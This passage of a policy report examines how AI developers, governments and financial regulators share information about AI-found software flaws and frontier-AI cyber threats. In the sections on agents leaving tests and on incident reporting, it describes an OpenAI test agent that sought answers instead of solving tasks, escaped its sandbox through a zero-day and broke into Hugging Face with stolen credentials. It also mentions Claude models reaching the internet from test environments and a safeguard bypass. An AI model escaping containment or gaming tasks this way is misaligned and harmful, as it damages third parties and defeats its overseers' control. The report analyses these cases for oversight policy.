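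What an exercise can test also depends on who attends. The national cyber security agencies, which belong to the other G7 group, would handle the technical details of a real flaw. If only financial authorities attend, someone has to play the agencies from a script, and the exercise won't reveal any delay between the two groups.

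## What AI developers disclose, and to whom

In most of the exchanges described so far, a victim, a security company or a government agency learned of a threat first and decided whom to tell. In 2026 an AI developer was often the first to know, because its own model had found the flaw or broken into somebody's systems. An AI developer can learn of thousands of flaws in other people's software within weeks, and it mostly decides for itself whom to tell. The EU's new reporting duty, for example, falls on the software's maker rather than on the AI developer that found the flaw.

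### Who got into Project Glasswing

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, it did not release the model publicly but gave selected organisations access for defensive work. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), named after the programme, lists eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and one bank, JPMorganChase. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use of the model and donated $4 million to groups that secure open-source software.

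On 2 June, Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, according to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, and for most of them Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Yong lists Canada, France, Germany, Italy and Japan among the new countries. The organisations with access included ENISA and Swift, which runs the payment messaging network.

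Choosing members by their reach makes sense because a fix to a widely used program protects everyone who installs it. But such a fix doesn't help a medium-sized bank whose weakest software is a system it wrote itself decades ago.

At first, partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing had to keep their findings inside the programme. In mid-May, Anthropic began telling them that they could share findings, tools and code with regulators, industry groups, software maintainers and the public, as long as they followed the usual rules of responsible disclosure, according to Quartz (2026). An Anthropic spokeswoman said that the partners had originally asked for confidentiality, Tech Brew reported. Regulators had privately pressed for wider sharing, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. At the request of the governor of the Bank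 of England, Anthropic was also preparing to brief the Financial Stability Board, which brings together the financial authorities of the major economies.

For about five weeks, a bank in the programme was not allowed to warn its rivals if it found a flaw in software they also used. The new terms allow such warnings but don't require them, so the free-rider problem remains.

### From a finding to a patch

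Besides supplying its partners, Anthropic scans open-source software itself. The model identifies a possible flaw, which may be a crash or only a suspected weakness. One of six outside security firms then tries to reproduce it, judges its severity and writes a report, which goes privately to the software's maintainers. They write and release a patch, and the flaw usually gets a CVE number or a GitHub advisory.

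The embargo currently lasts 90 days, or until about 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner. If Anthropic reports a flaw on 1 September and no patch is released, the details become public on 30 November. If the maintainer releases a patch on 21 September, the details become public around 5 November, which gives users about six weeks to install the patch.

Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the wait before disclosure to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, starting with flaws reported on 1 January 2027. A maintainer who is making progress can get another 14 days. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days. If a maintainer doesn't reply within 15 days, Anthropic will aim to pass the report to an outside coordinator. It will generally withhold full technical details for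 30 days after a patch.

The shorter deadlines fit the economic argument that secrecy protects less when attackers can find the same flaw cheaply, but they will be hard on volunteers. Several maintainers have told Anthropic that they are short of capacity, and some have asked it to slow down, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing: An initial update* (May 2026). Anthropic promises to agree on a pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. If that pace is sustainable for maintainers, Anthropic will know about some flaws that it has not yet reported, and no deadline that the public can see will have started for them.

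Anthropic publishes a "hash" of each finding it has reported or plans to report, so that outsiders can check its claims later. A hash is a short string of characters computed from a text. Nobody can work back from it to the text, but anyone who later receives the text can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had committed to those details. The hashes are useful for auditing Anthropic, but a bank can't learn from them which software is weak.

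Anthropic's policy has no routine step for warning national response teams or the organisations that run the affected software. They normally hear of a flaw when the patch comes out. This is standard practice in coordinated disclosure, and it limits how many people could leak the flaw. Joining the G7 Cyber Expert Group, or even FS-ISAC, therefore gives no early view of the flaws the model has found.

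### Where the reports pile up

The May figures come from Anthropic's May update and from *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), which quoted the dashboard when it was new. The November figures come from the dashboard itself (Anthropic, 2026). They cover open-source software only.

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
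| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

There are backlogs at every step. By November, the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 of the 6,376 candidates they had reviewed, but only 1,862 findings had gone to maintainers by this route. Anthropic had sent maintainers another 3,225 directly, without the independent check. Roughly 28,000 candidates had therefore reached neither a reviewer nor a maintainer. Up to 4,100 confirmed flaws were waiting to be reported (fewer if many are duplicates), and almost 4,500 reported flaws had no known patch.

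In May, Anthropic attributed the small number of patches partly to timing, since most maintainers were still early in their 90 days. That reason no longer applies to the flaws reported by 22 May, which had all passed the 90-day mark by 20 August. Even if all 629 patches had gone to that first batch of 1,596 flaws, about 60% of the batch would still have been unpatched in November. Some of those may have turned out to be duplicates, or maintainers may have fixed them without telling anyone, which Anthropic thinks makes its count of patches too low. But it would take a lot of unreported fixes to close the gap.

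Flaws are fixed faster when the people who find them don't have to report them to someone else. In the three weeks after Anthropic released a scanning tool for companies, customers used it to patch over 2,100 vulnerabilities. Anthropic attributes the speed largely to companies fixing their own code, whereas open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers and coordinated disclosure.

In response to the shortage of human reviewers, Anthropic now lets maintainers choose to receive vulnerability reports that no reviewer has checked. *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), published on 8 October, introduced OSS Scanner, and *OSS Scanner* (2026) explains that enrolled projects get the model's reports as soon as it has scanned their code. Maintainers no longer wait for a reviewer, but they have to check the reports themselves. Anthropic recommends the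 service only for projects that already keep up with verified reports, and there may not be many of those.

### How far outsiders can check the counts

The most persistent critic of these figures is Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck, a company that sells data on which vulnerabilities matter. In VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), he counted 442 CVEs credited to Anthropic by 9 November, about 0.5% of all those published in 2026. Attackers had used two of the 442. He also found only 217 fixed flaws in Anthropic's ledger, the public list of hashes, 15 more than in September.

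Anthropic's dashboard lists 629 patches, nearly three times as many as its ledger, which the company updates rarely and in bulk. The two also differed in September, when Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, compared 421 patches on the dashboard with 202 in the ledger. Since then, the count has risen by 208 on the dashboard and by 15 in the ledger. Anthropic should reconcile the two counts, since it asks the public to trust its figures.

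Garrity also cites a jump in "duplicates", from two to well over 1,600, which shows that the model had reported the same bugs repeatedly. He took it as a sign that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic withheld them, but Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that matches another of Anthropic's own, and puts flaws that were already known in a different category. The 18 published findings that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them are better evidence for his worry.

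The severity of the flaws is also disputed. Among findings that both Claude and a maintainer had rated by September, Claude rated 91.5% as critical or high, while maintainers gave 51.3% those ratings. The maintainers of curl, a data transfer tool that runs on billions of devices, had assessed 25 of 34 published OSS Scanner reports by November. They accepted six, all as low severity, and decided the other 19 were not vulnerabilities. Anthropic's 94.2% rate of "true positives" is not directly comparable with these results because it includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainer is unlikely to fix. A bank needs the maintainer's judgment of whether a bug endangers anyone, not just a reviewer's confirmation that it exists. However, curl is probably a harder test than most projects because it has had unusually close scrutiny for years.

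Attackers have used only two of the 442 flaws, but this is weak evidence that the flaws were harmless. Coordinated disclosure is meant to get a flaw patched before attackers learn of it, so the number would also be low if disclosure had worked.

All this concerns open-source software, the smaller part of the project. Anthropic's partners verified at least 129,000 flaws between April and July, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Of these and the 5,500 found by Anthropic's own scanning, more than 33,000 had a critical or high rating by October. The partners' count in May had been just over 10,000. Anthropic expects the true impact to be at least five times higher because it surveyed only some partners, but partners who answer a survey may well be those with the most to report. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, replies to VulnCheck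 that when a partner such as Microsoft or Cisco quietly patches its own products, the fix never appears in the public ledger. The ledger therefore understates what the programme has achieved and leaves the larger claim almost impossible to check.

### Firefox and the daily count of critical flaws

Public patch records offer a partial check. Aldasoro and colleagues found that monthly security fixes in the Firefox browser rose sixfold after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Fixes are a better measure than findings because somebody has judged the problem worth repairing and because browsers mostly update themselves. It is unclear whether the pace will last or fall as the model runs out of bugs to find.

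The same bulletin reports that the number of newly published critical CVEs roughly doubled, from 10 a day to almost 20. The higher figure covers only the seven weeks from 1 April to 18 May 2026, and the count had already risen from about seven a day in 2018–21. Aldasoro and colleagues think Mythos and other coding models may explain the latest jump, but they caution that other factors also raise the count.

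Flaws credited to Anthropic or Glasswing explain little of the rise. Ten extra critical flaws a day for those seven weeks comes to nearly 500, but Garrity's list of 300 credited flaws contained only 39 critical ones by late September, after almost six months. Glasswing partners may have published many more under their own names. Other likely sources are software written hastily with AI assistance and researchers using other models. The cause makes little difference to a bank that has to patch the flaws.

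### OpenAI's identity checks

OpenAI instead released GPT-5.5 to the public with safeguards, then expanded Trusted Access for Cyber, a scheme in which security workers who verify their identity get fewer refusals for authorised defensive work. It also gave some organisations that protect critical infrastructure a limited preview of GPT-5.5-Cyber. OpenAI trained this version mainly to be more permissive with legitimate security tasks, and Yong notes that OpenAI did not intend it to be much more capable than the public one.

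| | Project Glasswing, April 2026 | Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Who can use the model at all | Selected organisations | The public |
| What vetted users gain | The model itself | Fewer refusals |
| Basis for admission | Importance of the organisation's software | Verified identity and trust |
| Main weakness | Leaves out most defenders | Depends on safeguards holding for everyone else |

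The two approaches have since converged. OpenAI first gave its next models, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners whose names it shared with the US government. In October, Anthropic replaced Glasswing's single level of access with three, and individuals such as independent researchers and open-source maintainers can apply for the lowest, according to Anthropic.

In a test of 50 attack tasks on Claude Opus 5.5, the safeguards at the lowest access level blocked 46. At the middle level, which is for authorised penetration testers, they blocked none, and the model completed 34, the same number as with no safeguards. An applicant who lies to get into the middle level therefore gets the model's full capability, so preventing misuse at that level depends almost entirely on the identity checks.

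### Agents that left their tests

In July 2026, an AI agent that OpenAI was testing entered the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI disclosed the incident. On 30 July, Anthropic published an account of three cases it had found in which a Claude model reached the internet from a test environment and accessed real systems, according to the summary on Anthropic's *Security* page. Anthropic also described what it was changing as a result.

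In ordinary incident reporting, the victim knows the most and has reason to keep quiet. When a developer's AI agent breaks into a company's systems, the evidence is split between the two. The developer has a record of what the agent was told to do and what it did, while the company knows which of its data and customers were at risk. If the company notices first, it sees an unexplained break-in and may spend days looking for a nonexistent criminal group. It may also report indicators to its sector centre that point to an AI laboratory. If the developer has noticed too, calling the company within the hour would save most of that work.

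A developer's voluntary account of an incident is welcome, but the developer is also the party at fault and chooses how much to publish. Other defenders would benefit most from knowing when the agent escaped, when someone noticed, when the affected company found out, and when anyone else at risk found out. A response team could then judge whether developers detect such incidents early enough for a warning to help.

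By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contain and test their models, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks, Euronews reports* (2026). The Commission appears to have wanted more information than the companies had volunteered, even after a public account in July.

### Weaknesses in cryptography

Late in 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic told the US government about weaknesses their models had found in cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages secret and proves who sent a payment. In early December, The New York Times reported that the National Security Agency (NSA) had asked the two companies to pause this research and limit any further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. Digg summarised the report in *NSA asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause cryptography research, NYT reports* (2026).

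On 5 December, the companies published the *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* (2026). They wrote that they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks, but they did not announce a pause. They judged that the weaknesses posed no immediate threat to the public.

The usual embargo suits this kind of finding badly. A program's maintainer can release a patch for a flaw, but a weakness in a widely used method may have no single owner. Removing it could mean agreeing on a new standard and changing every product that relies on the old one, which takes years. Ninety days would be far too short, but an embargo that lasts for years is hard to keep because a later model may find the same weakness even if no one leaks it.

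Shafi Goldwasser, a cryptographer and Turing Award winner, similarly argued in *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less* (2026) for careful disclosure but against slowing the research, since nobody can assume that discoveries will stay inside one country or a few laboratories. The case for slowing down is also reasonable, because each new finding is another secret to protect and a small team leaks less than a large one. A pause could also give the government time to work out which systems are exposed. Goldwasser's argument seems stronger against a pause of more than a few months. If rivals trail the leading models by less than a year, a long pause mainly delays the people who would design the replacements.

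No date seems to be public for when other countries were told, if they were told at all. The same methods protect payments in Frankfurt, Tokyo and Rome, so the finance ministries and central banks in the G7 group had an obvious interest in knowing. The NSA may have told its Five Eyes partners, but that would leave out four of the G7 countries. The NSA also has a reason to tell nobody, because it breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones. The companies could tell allied governments themselves, but they would have to weigh that against the wishes of an agency that had just asked them to keep the work small.

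Urging everyone to change cryptographic methods can protect other countries without describing a weakness. On 2 December, Anthropic published a joint statement on the move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand attacks by quantum computers. The two statements may be unrelated, but if the weaknesses are in older methods, a bank that replaced those methods early would be safer even without knowing about the weaknesses.

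### What developers tell each other

A trick that gets around one model's safeguards often works on another, so developers can benefit from warning each other. Some years ago, Anthropic proposed in *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* that developers disclose significant risks and remedies to one another, modelled on coordinated disclosure for software.

In March 2025 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced that its member companies had agreed to share information about weaknesses in their models, threats involving misuse, and capabilities that cause concern. The companies are direct competitors, and much of this information could embarrass them or reveal how a model works. The Forum appears to have published little about how much they share, so it is hard to say whether the agreement has changed anything. Because the parties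 are AI companies, a bank supervisor gets no warnings from the agreement unless somebody passes them on.

When AI developers find flaws in other people's software, their reports can overlap. If four developers scan the same program, its maintainer may receive four reports of one bug, each with a different format and deadline. On 25 June, about 20 founding members, including Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, launched Akrites, which gives important open-source projects a shared response team and a single disclosure process, according to *Policy Pulse* (2026). This is a sensible remedy for duplicate reports, but it would do more for the backlog of unfixed bugs if it also brought in people to write patches. Anthropic has since offered $35 million in credits to groups that help maintainers, including for patching, according to its *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos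 5 to more defenders*. The credits pay for a model's work, but a maintainer still has to decide whether to accept the result.

### Who should get access first

The argument for early access is that it gives defenders time to fix flaws before attackers can use them. Mozilla's repairs to Firefox are the clearest example. Aldasoro and colleagues want authorities to cooperate so that defenders get frontier models before attackers do. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, some perhaps without safeguards. CBS News' *OpenAI, Anthropic, tech leaders warn of "limited window"* (2026) reports that in August more than 100 signatories, including the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft, warned of a "limited window" to strengthen defences.

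How useful the window is depends on repairs, and the record on repairs is mixed. Companies that fixed their own products seem to have used the time well. In open-source software, the public gained nothing from a finding that went unreported from May to November while the window continued to shrink.

Critics make two complaints on behalf of organisations left out of the programme. One is that it is unfair, because large American companies got months of help that a small bank in Italy did not. Anthropic replies that it chose organisations whose repairs protect others, and it has widened access twice. That answer works for shared software that updates itself. The other complaint is that the programme can make outsiders less safe, because attackers can use each patch to find the flaw it fixes. Organisations that install patches slowly then face a steady supply of newly revealed flaws, which is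 a good reason to warn them before a large release of fixes.

Any group of 200 organisations risks leaks. Anthropic requires new members to meet security standards and publishes only hashes until an embargo ends. Still, information about Mythos leaked before Anthropic announced the model, according to a bulletin note by Aldasoro and colleagues. A partner's list of unpatched flaws would be far more useful to an attacker than news of a product.

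Anthropic and some of its partners also have a commercial interest in Project Glasswing. Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, called the project "a fantastic PR move", denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws, and objected that Anthropic withheld the details and asked for trust. Yong reports similar accusations that the company amplified fear to draw attention to its products. Partners become paying customers once they use up their credits, at $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Security vendors in the programme also get a head start on competitors outside it.

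The commercial interest is real, but the danger could be real too. In the AI Security Institute's tests, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well as Mythos Preview. This supports Schneier's doubt that Mythos was unique, but it also makes the threat more credible, since two companies had built models with such abilities. His complaint about missing details is better supported, because Anthropic's two counts of patches don't match.

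Much of the dispute is about who chooses the members. A company that sells the model has reason to favour good customers, and governments can override its choices, as happened in June when an American export restriction cut foreign users off from newer Claude models. Anthropic suggested at the launch that an independent body, with members from companies and governments, might be ideal for running such projects in the medium term. An outside body could publish its admission rules and hear appeals from rejected applicants, such as banks. It would still need developers to provide their strongest models, and French or Japanese members would want assurance that they couldn't suddenly lose access.

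## Official channels set up for frontier AI threats

Users outside the United States had no access to two of the strongest models available for cyber defence from 12 June 2026 until 1 July. In the same months, governments and financial authorities were setting up new channels for sharing information about frontier AI threats. Most of these channels are national, so a foreign bank depends on decisions made in other countries for access to the models and news of what the models find.

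### Nineteen days without access

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June with safeguards against hacking. It gave selected defenders Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of the safeguards lifted. Three days later, the US government issued an export control directive, and Anthropic disabled both models for foreign users. According to Yong, officials were worried about a way round the safeguards that could let people use Fable 5 to find software flaws.

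The US Commerce Secretary then allowed 100 vetted American organisations, including banks and government agencies, to use Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained restricted. The government lifted the control after Anthropic added a safeguard against the bypass.

The cut showed that one government can remove a defensive tool from its allies' banks within days. The Australian bank supervisor, APRA, calls this "sovereign access" risk. There is no public evidence that anyone abroad was attacked because of the cut. On 24 June, while it was still in force, an APRA member gave a speech urging organisations with early access to frontier models to share vulnerability information and defensive insights with their peers.

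Such sharing could partly make up for lost access. The directive concerned the use of the models, so an American bank could presumably still have told an Italian one about a flaw that Mythos 5 had found. But the Italian bank could not have used the model to examine its own private code, and no other bank could have done that for it.

The bypass was itself a threat worth warning others about, because it could let someone use Fable 5 to find flaws. Supervisors in Frankfurt and Tokyo therefore had reason to want the details, but it isn't publicly known whether the US government gave them any.

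The leaders issued their Evian statement five days after the directive, and they also discussed giving "trusted partners" access to such models. *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), President Trump's executive order of 2 June, had used the same phrase. Under the order, AI developers can voluntarily give the US government access to a model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners, and can choose those partners together with the government. The order doesn't specify whether partners may be foreign.

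Allies would benefit more from a promise of continued access than from a place on the list. In June, some foreign organisations were already in Anthropic's programme, but membership did not protect their access. The G7 does not appear to have published any terms for a trusted partners scheme. A full 30-day review could also use up one of the four to seven months defenders have before open-weight models catch up, unless officials spend that time getting flaws fixed.

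### Gold Eagle

The same executive order gave the Treasury 30 days to set up an American clearing house for software flaws, later named Gold Eagle, in consultation with the National Cyber Director, the National Security Agency and CISA. The clearing house was to find and check flaws, decide which to repair first, help distribute patches, and coordinate scanning so that organisations don't all search the same software. Companies take part voluntarily.

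The government launched Gold Eagle on 14 July, 12 days late. The White House (2026) wrote that it had "already begun to intake and prioritize" vulnerabilities, but named no companies and gave no counts. The White House had also not specified who would run daily operations or how they would protect sensitive data, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026). The clearing house cannot order anyone to fix a flaw.

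A month later, CISA described a narrower system, software that takes in AI-assisted reports, checks them and removes duplicates. According to *CISA Unveils Gold Eagle for AI Vulnerability Reporting* (Jamison, 2026), reports that meet the standards for coordinated disclosure then open a case in VINCE, an existing online platform. Carnegie Mellon University's CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) runs VINCE, and its analysts handle the disclosure.

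Gold Eagle is therefore mostly a new entry point to an existing channel. The government says the entry point is open, but there is much less evidence that the later steps in the executive order are working. Those steps, which include ranking repairs across whole industries and getting patches to the companies that need them, would help a bank most.

#### Can it cope with the volume?

Katie Moussouris, a specialist in vulnerability disclosure, doubts that CERT/CC can afford enough analysts, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). Without more funding, reports could wait for weeks or months. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) notes that the order relies on existing budgets and that the Treasury did not specifically request money for the clearing house for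 the 2027 financial year.

A hypothetical team of 20 analysts, each handling two reports a day, would need 700 working days, almost three years, to clear a backlog the size of Anthropic's in November (roughly 28,000 possible flaws). If software could safely discard nine in ten reports as duplicates or mistakes, the team would need 70 days. Automated checking could therefore save a lot of time, provided it doesn't discard the dangerous flaws.

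Dan Lorenc, who runs the software security company Chainguard, thinks the worry about false reports is "probably a bit outdated" because people have become better at using the models. But the maintainers of curl rejected most of the reports they assessed from Anthropic's scanner, so false reports may still be a problem. A clearing house can save a software maker from reading duplicate reports, though the maker usually still has to make the final judgement.

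The clearing house helps only if finders use it, and Moussouris expects researchers around the world to keep scanning what they like and reporting directly to maintainers. Industry has also set up its own coordination projects, including the Linux Foundation's Akrites, Chainguard's Athena, and Lightwell from IBM and Red Hat. Unless the clearing house and these projects compare their lists, each can remove duplicates only from the reports it receives.

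The experts whom Cybersecurity Dive interviewed were more positive about using Gold Eagle to publicise patches. The government knows which industries foreign spies and criminal gangs are targeting, so it can tell a power company which of 50 patches to install first. It can also suggest a workaround when an old industrial system can't be patched.

#### Who will trust it with a flaw?

Companies may hesitate to report a flaw that has no fix. Shane Barney, a former government security chief, said there was little detail about how they would be protected, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. In September, the law firm Wiley Rein's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) advised companies to check whether the 2015 information-sharing Act covers their participation and, if it doesn't, to look for protection in contracts or government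 policies.

The Act's protection from lawsuits also generally depends on using the Department of Homeland Security's channel. CISA belongs to that department, but the Treasury leads Gold Eagle and a university runs VINCE, so submissions to those two may not be covered. The government could resolve this by stating publicly which submissions qualify.

A central store of unpatched flaws will also attract hackers. Moussouris asks why anyone would break into a thousand software projects when they could "hit the bug jackpot all in one place". The Congressional Research Service raises the same concern about the order's plans to gather threat data and model details in federal systems. Storing only enough detail to recognise duplicate reports, and leaving the rest with the software's maker, would reduce the risk but make reports harder for analysts to check.

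The Treasury's leadership is contentious too. Critics argue that researchers and software makers have built up trust in CERT/CC over decades and have no such relationship with the Treasury. Alex Stamos, chief security officer at Corridor, would rather restaff CISA, which Congress had given the job of warning about vulnerabilities. The Trump administration has cut CISA heavily. *As the White House touts its AI task force, CISA is conspicuously* (Geller, 2026) reports that the agency is also missing from a White House task force on AI. Experts told Geller that the task force could struggle to work with operators of critical infrastructure without CISA.

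The Treasury's responsibility for the clearing house could be useful to the G7, though, because the Treasury also co-chairs the G7 Cyber Expert Group, where it already meets the finance ministries and central banks that would need the warnings. It could tell them which patches to install first without revealing how any unpatched flaw works. The executive order does not provide for this or mention foreign governments taking part in the clearing house.

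Older channels are more open to foreigners. On 15 July, the day after the launch, CISA and the National Security Agency published *Establishing a Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Program to Work With Security Researchers* (2026) with Japan's response-team coordination centre and the Dutch and British cyber security agencies. The guide explains to software makers how to receive and handle reports of flaws.

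Gold Eagle does not appear to have published any results. Moussouris urged the government to record a baseline at the start, "or nobody will ever know if this helped". The number of reports received would be a poor measure of whether Gold Eagle helped, as it was for Automated Indicator Sharing.

### The American AI sharing centre

The United States also plans an AI information sharing and analysis centre (AI-ISAC) to spread information about AI security threats. Under President Trump's AI Action Plan of July 2025, the Department of Homeland Security, the Commerce Department's AI standards centre and the National Cyber Director's office are to set it up, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

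In February 2026, CISA's Nick Andersen called the project an "ongoing policy dialogue" and did not know when it would be finished, according to Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). There has been no public sign since then that the centre has opened.

The delay may partly reflect disagreement over whether an AI-ISAC is needed. IT-ISAC, the information technology industry's centre, argued for using existing centres instead in *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information*. IT-ISAC has an interest in this approach, but its argument is reasonable. A bank facing an AI-assisted attack can already report it to FS-ISAC and would gain little from reporting it to a second centre. An AI-ISAC would add more if it included AI developers, who see misuse of their models before the victims do.

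The government had earlier tried to fit AI into an existing network, CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, which brings agencies and companies together. In January 2025, CISA (2025) released a playbook for the collaborative that set out how partners, including international ones, could voluntarily share information about incidents and vulnerabilities in AI systems, and what CISA would do with it. The playbook was about attacks on AI systems, so it only partly fits the problem of 2026, in which a model that finds a flaw in payment software may be working as intended.

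A report in August proposed designating AI as a critical infrastructure sector, with CISA as the lead agency (Johnson, 2026, *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector*). The designation would give AI companies access to more federal services and probably make it clearer which agency they should call.

Reporting by victims is also unsettled. On 12 November, an American AI task force discussed how to encourage banks, energy companies and emergency services to report AI-powered attacks, according to EconoTimes' *AI Task Force Weighs Reporting as 2015 Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act Nears* (2026). Gold Eagle takes reports of flaws, while companies are supposed to report active attacks through the existing incident channels.

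### Financial authorities in other countries

Financial authorities elsewhere have mostly brought banks and officials together in small groups. The table compares these with the American plans.

| Channel | Members | What they share | Duty to take part | Foreign members | Published results |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle (US) | Federal agencies, open-source groups, infrastructure companies | Software flaws, repair priorities, patches | None | None announced | None known |
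| AI-ISAC (US, planned) | Not settled | AI security threats | None announced | Not settled | Not open |
| Task Force on AI-Driven Cyber Risks (Hong Kong) | Public and private experts | Threat intelligence | None announced | None announced | None known |
| Public-private working group (Japan) | Banks, technology firms, agencies, the central bank | A common view of the threat | None announced | None announced | Requests to financial firms from two authorities |
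| Taskforce of the monetary authority and the banks' association (Singapore) | The supervisor and banks | Ways to use AI in defence | None announced | None announced | None known |
| CMORG AI Taskforce (UK) | Drawn from a group of banks, insurers, market operators and authorities | Advice on defence and recovery | None | None announced | Guidance and a webinar |
| Industry roundtables (Australia) | Two supervisors and financial firms | Shared risks and preparation | None announced | None announced | A summary with a checklist for boards |

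(Foreign banks with local branches may well belong to some of these groups.)

Hong Kong's task force comes closest to a channel for live warnings. The Hong Kong Monetary Authority set it up for the "timely exchange of threat intelligence". In June, the authority told banks to review their defences on the assumption that attacks will come at machine speed. Yong lists the task force as established, but this doesn't show that it has sent any warnings. The authority is still developing a new framework for testing how banks respond and recover.

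Japan's group is broader and includes technology firms as well as banks, government agencies and the Bank of Japan. It aims to develop a common understanding of the threat. The Financial Services Agency and the central bank have separately asked financial institutions to take short-term measures. In Singapore, the supervisor and the banks share ways of using AI in cyber security and are to develop guidance on detecting and stopping AI-assisted attacks. This is useful for banks deciding what to buy or build, but they won't learn from it about flaws that attackers are currently using.

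Britain's Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG) predates the frontier models, and people in it already knew each other when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April. The Bank of England and the trade body UK Finance co-chair the group, and its members include the National Cyber Security Centre. It held a webinar on frontier AI on 14 May, according to a joint statement from the FCA (the conduct regulator), the Bank of England and the Treasury. By June, CMORG's AI Taskforce had also published guidance. The taskforce expects the time available for repairs to shrink from weeks to days, and sometimes to hours.

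That guidance is voluntary, and the authorities' joint statement introduced no new expectations. Supervisors can still act if a bank's defences fall short of existing rules.

In Australia, APRA's appeal to firms with early access addresses the free-rider problem more directly than the other arrangements do, because these firms hold information that their rivals lack. But responding is voluntary, and firms would have more reason to do so if APRA also protected them from legal claims or arranged for other firms to pay part of the cost. Yong does not report whether any firm shared a flaw as a result of the appeal.

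The European Union has concentrated on testing. The European Commission plans to be able to evaluate AI models itself, including their cyber abilities, in 2027, and to work with ENISA on a secure platform for testing AI in cyber security. OpenAI planned to extend GPT-5.5-Cyber to European authorities, and ENISA already had access to Anthropic's model. For now, ENISA can learn about the threat first-hand only as long as American companies and the American government allow it.

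European financial authorities have relied on letters and warnings. The European Central Bank wrote to bank chief executives, and the European Systemic Risk Board issued a warning on risks to the whole financial system. Such messages can push a board to act, but information flows only one way. Germany's supervisor has also created a division for short, targeted IT inspections, which could help it check whether banks act on these warnings.

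### Reporting incidents at AI developers

California, New York and the EU each require the largest AI developers to report certain serious incidents.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with fines possible from August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days in a voluntary code, depending on the harm |
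| Recipient | The state's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |

These duties cover harm or loss of control involving a model, but not flaws that a model finds in somebody else's software. For example, none of the three would require Anthropic to report a weakness its model found in a payment system.

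The break-in at Hugging Face in July shows how high the thresholds are. OpenAI had told an agent running without the usual safeguards to solve the exploit-writing tasks in ExploitGym. The agent looked for the answers instead. It used a zero-day in an internal OpenAI service to reach the internet, guessed that Hugging Face might hold the solutions, and ran code on its systems with the help of stolen credentials. Hugging Face reported that the intruder had gained limited access to internal data and credentials.

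California's definition mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophe, which means more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage, and nothing like that happened. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get round controls in a way that clearly raises the risk of catastrophe, but lawyers could argue about whether this agent did so. The EU's voluntary code fits the case better because it sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cyber security breaches. However, the AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and one of the two models involved was unreleased while the other was in limited preview.

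Even a report that meets the threshold may not reach the people who could use it. California's emergency office may pass reports to the federal government but doesn't have to. New York's system is more promising for finance, because reports go to the department that supervises banks and insurers, including some foreign banks' New York branches. An official who reads that an AI agent has broken into a software supplier could check which of those banks use that supplier.

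In the EU, reports under the AI Act go to AI regulators, while banks and other companies report incidents to bank supervisors and national response teams under two other laws. The AI Act allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with foreign regulators under confidentiality agreements. No report under the three laws goes automatically to a cyber agency in another country.

A 15-day deadline works for a regulator who wants to learn from an incident, but it is far too long for a company whose credentials an AI agent has just stolen, or for that company's national response team.

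### Countries outside the circle

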